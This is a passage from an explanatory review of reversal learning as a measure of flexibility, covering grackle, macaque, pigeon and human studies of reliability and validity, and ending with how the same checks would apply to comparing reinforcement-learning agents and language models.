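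Persistence may partly explain the missing correlations. A bird that keeps trying something that doesn't work makes more errors after a reversal, but it also has more chances to open a stiff door. In grey squirrels, persistence predicted success on a puzzle, while the rate at which the animals changed tactics did not. Two tests could therefore draw on a common ability and still show no correlation, because persistence helps on one and hurts on the other. The missing correlations are a good reason not to substitute one test for another, but they are weaker evidence that the tests have nothing in common.

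### The response-inhibition account

Neuroscientists long interpreted reversal more narrowly, as a measure of response inhibition. Much of their evidence came from monkeys, which reversed poorly after surgeons used suction to remove the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The region therefore seemed to suppress the previously rewarded response.

But suction also destroys nerve fibres that only pass through or near the region. Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, instead used a toxin that kills neurons and spares passing fibres. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, macaques with these lesions reversed normally, but the deficit reappeared when researchers suctioned out just a narrow strip at the back of the region. Damaged fibres therefore probably explain at least part of the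 older result. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, identified fibres that carry the chemical messenger acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex as one candidate.

*Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* looked for the relevant circuit in healthy animals. The researchers scanned nine macaques before and after teaching them reversals, and compared them with ten that learned similar tasks without reversals and ten that learned nothing. Grey matter changed in four frontal areas, including the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring insula. This suggests that reversal depends on a network, but it doesn't show what each area contributes.

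The macaque lesions undermined a claim about where the brain handles reversal. Reversal may still require inhibition, which another area could supply. The effect also differs between species, since the same kind of toxin does impair reversal in marmosets and rodents.

Other findings are more direct evidence against inhibition as the main explanation. Izquierdo and colleagues note that animals with orbitofrontal damage typically struggle on their first reversal but not on later ones, although every reversal requires them to inhibit a recently rewarded response. Logan cites an experiment in which rats genetically modified to have better inhibition learned reversals no faster than ordinary rats.

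Drug studies in marmosets suggest that a poor score can have at least two causes. Depleting serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex impaired reversal, while depleting dopamine there did not. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, depleting dopamine rather than serotonin impaired reversal, and the extra errors did not come from persisting with the previously rewarded choice.

Izquierdo and colleagues think an animal may rely on understanding how the task is organised, as well as on learning from rewards and expecting reversals. They leave open how these three abilities relate to other tests of flexibility. If they are right, how much an animal relies on each ability will vary with the design of the experiment. For example, an animal may rely mostly on learning from missed rewards in its first reversal and mostly on expecting the change by its tenth.

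### Do the same birds stay fast?

If a reversal score reflects a lasting trait, an animal that scores well once should tend to score well again. McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023), in *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures*, tested this in the Tempe grackles. Repeatability is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between individuals:

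repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Nine birds completed 68 reversals in total. After adjusting for the general improvement with practice, the researchers estimated a repeatability of 0.13, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.43. This was higher than in simulated data where the birds performed at random, but so low that researchers can learn little about a bird from a single reversal. If the estimate is right and the noise is independent from one reversal to the next, they would have to average about 27 reversals per bird to get a score with a reliability of 0.8. The stopping rule may have lowered the estimate, because it made nearly every bird finish with two scores of 50 trials or fewer.

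McCune and colleagues then compared reversal learning with performance on two puzzle boxes, one plastic and one wooden. Each box offered four ways to get food, such as pulling a string or pushing a door. Once a bird had mastered one way, the researchers disabled it and timed how long the bird took to try another. Across the three tasks, repeatability in 15 birds was 0.36, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.64.

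Oddly, the birds were more consistent across different tasks than within one. McCune and colleagues suggest that the boxes were simpler for the birds because the food stayed visible, whereas in the tube test, conflicting memories and a preference for one side could add noise. The difference may also come from the units, because the within-task analysis counted trials and the cross-task analysis converted everything to seconds. A bird that is slow to approach the table will take many seconds on every task, even if it needs few attempts. Some of the agreement between tasks could therefore reflect how eager each bird was to take part.

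Convergent validity is agreement between tests that should measure the same thing. Researchers also need discriminant validity, which means that the score should agree less well with tests of something else. The grackle evidence is weaker here, because birds that did well on serial reversals were also better at withholding a response to an unrewarded stimulus, a standard test of self-control. Inhibition may therefore contribute to reversal in grackles after all, or the self-control test may partly measure flexibility.

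In an earlier study of the Santa Barbara grackles, Logan found no agreement between reversal learning and a second task, in which the birds learned to drop objects into a tube of water to raise a floating peanut. Heavy objects worked best until Logan added a magnet that caught them, which gave the birds a reason to change their preference. The birds that adjusted to the magnet were not the ones that reversed fastest with the coloured tubes. But only five birds took both tests, too few to detect anything but an extremely strong relationship.

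### From tubes to puzzle boxes

Training animals on one skill and testing them on another gives stronger evidence than a correlation. After the tube experiment, Logan and colleagues gave the puzzle boxes to both the birds trained on serial reversals and the controls. The trained birds were faster to try a new way in when the researchers closed the old one, and they succeeded with more of the four ways in. The training probably caused the difference, because the researchers had assigned birds to the groups at random.

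The trained birds may have become generally quicker to change their behaviour, or they may just have learned not to give up after finding an empty tube. They had met many more empty tubes than the controls, whose extra trials used yellow tubes that always held food, and they had always found food eventually by looking elsewhere. A control group that found food in a random half of its tubes would help to separate these explanations, because those birds would also meet empty tubes but would have no preference to reverse.

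Lukas and colleagues expected birds with a high fitted learning rate (α) and a low fitted choice sensitivity (β) to solve more options. The number solved was unrelated to α, but it had a U-shaped relationship with β on both boxes, where birds with a low or high β solved more options than birds in between. They suggest that low-β birds explore more, while high-β birds waste less time on an option that has stopped working. This is plausible, but they had data from only 15 birds on one box and 12 on the other, so one or two unusual birds could produce much of the curve.

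The results for speed are even less clear. Lukas and colleagues write that the time birds took to try a new option on the plastic box had a U-shaped relationship with α only. But the interval they report for that curve, −0.06 to 1.30, includes zero, while the interval for β, 0.28 to 1.87, does not. The evidence that training helped the birds is therefore stronger than the evidence about which parameter was responsible.

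There are also signs that the training had lasting effects. After their release, birds whose parameters had changed more seemed to switch more often between foods and foraging techniques, in observations lasting up to eight months.

### Fast learners that reverse slowly

If reversal speed were part of a general ability to learn, fast learners should also reverse fast. The faster learners among the 19 Tempe grackles did reverse faster. But Logan lists three species in which faster learners were slower to reverse (song sparrows, Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays) and one in which the two speeds were unrelated (spotted bowerbirds).

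The choice of score can make fast learners look less flexible. A difference score subtracts the number of trials for initial learning from the number for reversal, which automatically makes slow learners look more flexible. In seven Santa Barbara grackles, Logan found a correlation of −0.50 between the number of trials a bird took to learn and its difference score, though with so few birds this was far from statistically significant. Using the plain number of reversal trials for the same birds, the correlation is only −0.17.

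A broader approach is to give each animal several tests and look for a general factor, as psychologists do with human intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for about half of the variation in scores. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes a set of tests given to 22 pigeons. The birds learned which pictures went together, remembered a colour over a delay of up to eight seconds, completed five reversals, and pecked a circle as soon as it lit up.

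When the researchers included reaction time, they found two factors instead of one. They then left reaction time out because they thought it might mostly reflect movement. All the remaining measures contributed positively to the first factor. The table gives results from the end of training. A loading is the correlation between a measure and the factor.

| Measure | Correlation with reversal score | Loading on first factor |
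|---|---|---|
| Learning picture pairs | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Memory with no delay | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Memory loss over the delay | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Reversal (average of fourth and fifth) | | 0.81 |
| Reaction time | 0.29 | left out |

This is weak evidence for a general ability. Two of the four measures came from the same memory task, and learning picture pairs contributed very little. The first factor accounted for 45% of the variation, but by a rough calculation, four unrelated measures would give about 40% in a sample this small, because some would correlate by chance. The researchers call the analysis underpowered. They also point out that every test used food rewards and the same kind of touchscreen, so the birds' hunger or ease with the equipment could make the scores correlate.

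In the battery, pigeons that were more accurate at the start of one of the third, fourth and fifth reversals tended to be more accurate at the start of the others, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Accuracy on the first reversal did not predict accuracy on the second, and neither predicted accuracy on later reversals. This fits the idea that early and late reversals draw on different abilities. It also means that an experiment with a single reversal, which is common in rodent research, may not measure the trait that shows up after practice. Part of the later consistency may come from a preference for one colour, since the strongest correlation was between the third and fifth reversals, which rewarded the same colour.

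### Testing people twice

In people, the usual check is test-retest reliability, the agreement between scores from two sessions. The results for reversal learning vary widely. In 2022, Maria Waltmann and colleagues reported good to excellent reliability in 40 people, for both behavioural scores and fitted parameters. In 2023, Jessica Schaaf and colleagues reported on 47 people who did a reversal task online twice, five weeks apart. The reliability of their fitted parameters ranged from 0.01 to 0.71, depending on the parameter and the model.

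Reliability depends heavily on the method of estimation. Waltmann and colleagues got their best results when they fitted both sessions in one statistical model, which uses the whole group's data to steady each person's estimates. This reduces noise, but it can also let one session influence the estimate for the other, so the two estimates are not fully independent. A clinician who has seen a patient only once could not expect the same reliability.

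Everyone's scores can also shift up or down while their ranking stays the same. Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026), in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, had 90 students do a 70/30 reversal task. The students walked between separate laptops to make each choice in one half of the session, and had the laptops within arm's reach in the other. The order of the halves was random, and each had 160 trials.

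Accuracy was about the same in both conditions. But students who walked first repeated their choices more often when they then stood still, while those who stood still first showed no significant change. For the same rate of repetition while walking, the first group's rate when standing still was about 11 percentage points higher than the second group's. Individual differences were fairly consistent across conditions, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.68 for repeating a choice after a win and after a loss.

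Huang and colleagues conclude that recent physical activity can bias the scores, but practice may explain much of the effect more simply. People may repeat their choices more in the second half of any session, and slightly more when standing still. These two effects would add up for people who walk first and roughly cancel out for people who stand still first, which matches the data. Testing a group on the same version twice would show how much of the shift is due to practice.

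Whatever the cause, a shift like this would matter to a clinician comparing a patient's score with a fixed cut-off, but not much to a researcher comparing people who switch quickly with people who switch slowly, provided everyone did the tasks in the same order. The correlations also come from a single session, so they can't show whether a person would score similarly a month later.

### The same evidence for an artificial agent

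Researchers would need similar checks to claim that one artificial agent is more flexible than another. They would first check whether the difference remains when they repeat the test with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance events. A reinforcement-learning agent trained from a new seed is like another animal of the same breed, while running a language model again with frozen weights is more like retesting the same animal. The 200 runs per schedule in the planet task therefore gave precise measurements of three models, but three subjects are too few to show whether models that do well on one task also do well on another.

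Many repeats are needed even when agents truly differ. For example, among the simple Q-learners that find a newly rewarded lever only by random exploration, an agent that explores on 10% of trials needs 20 trials on average to find it, and one that explores on 20% needs 10. Although the second agent is twice as fast by design, the waits vary so much that the repeatability of a single reversal for this pair is only about 0.10, close to the grackles' 0.13. Averaging 100 reversals raises the reliability to about 0.91.

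The second check is to reword the instructions without changing the task. If all the scores rise or fall together, the ranking is still informative, as it was for the students who walked. If the order changes, the scores reflect the combination of model and prompt. In Ye's test with failing tools, GPT-5.5 scored below DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the standard instructions but above it once Ye added the win-stay/lose-shift instruction. That instruction did more than reword the task, because it told the models what to do, but the result shows that changing the prompt can reverse a ranking.

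Changing the size of the rewards is another useful test. Giving ten points instead of one doesn't change which option is better, but it may change an agent's behaviour a lot. In the softmax rule, multiplying all the values by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The average untrained grackle in Lukas and colleagues' model starts with a 7% chance of trying the new tube and shifts its preference gradually. With rewards and starting values ten times larger, it would almost never try the new tube at first, visiting the old one roughly 55 times before switching within a few trials. Its transition curve would look like flexible switching, even though its learning rate would be the same.

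Finally, the ranking should hold across different kinds of change. Some existing results count against this. In the same game, Disco103 adapted better than A2C to a mirrored picture but worse to a reversed reward. Even agreement between tasks would not be enough to show a general ability to adapt, because larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. A reversal score would need to predict how well a model copes with, for example, failing tools, and do so better than the model's initial learning speed or its accuracy when nothing changes. Li and colleagues' seven tests of 16 models are the right kind of data for this comparison, though models from the same developer share much of their training and so are not fully independent subjects.
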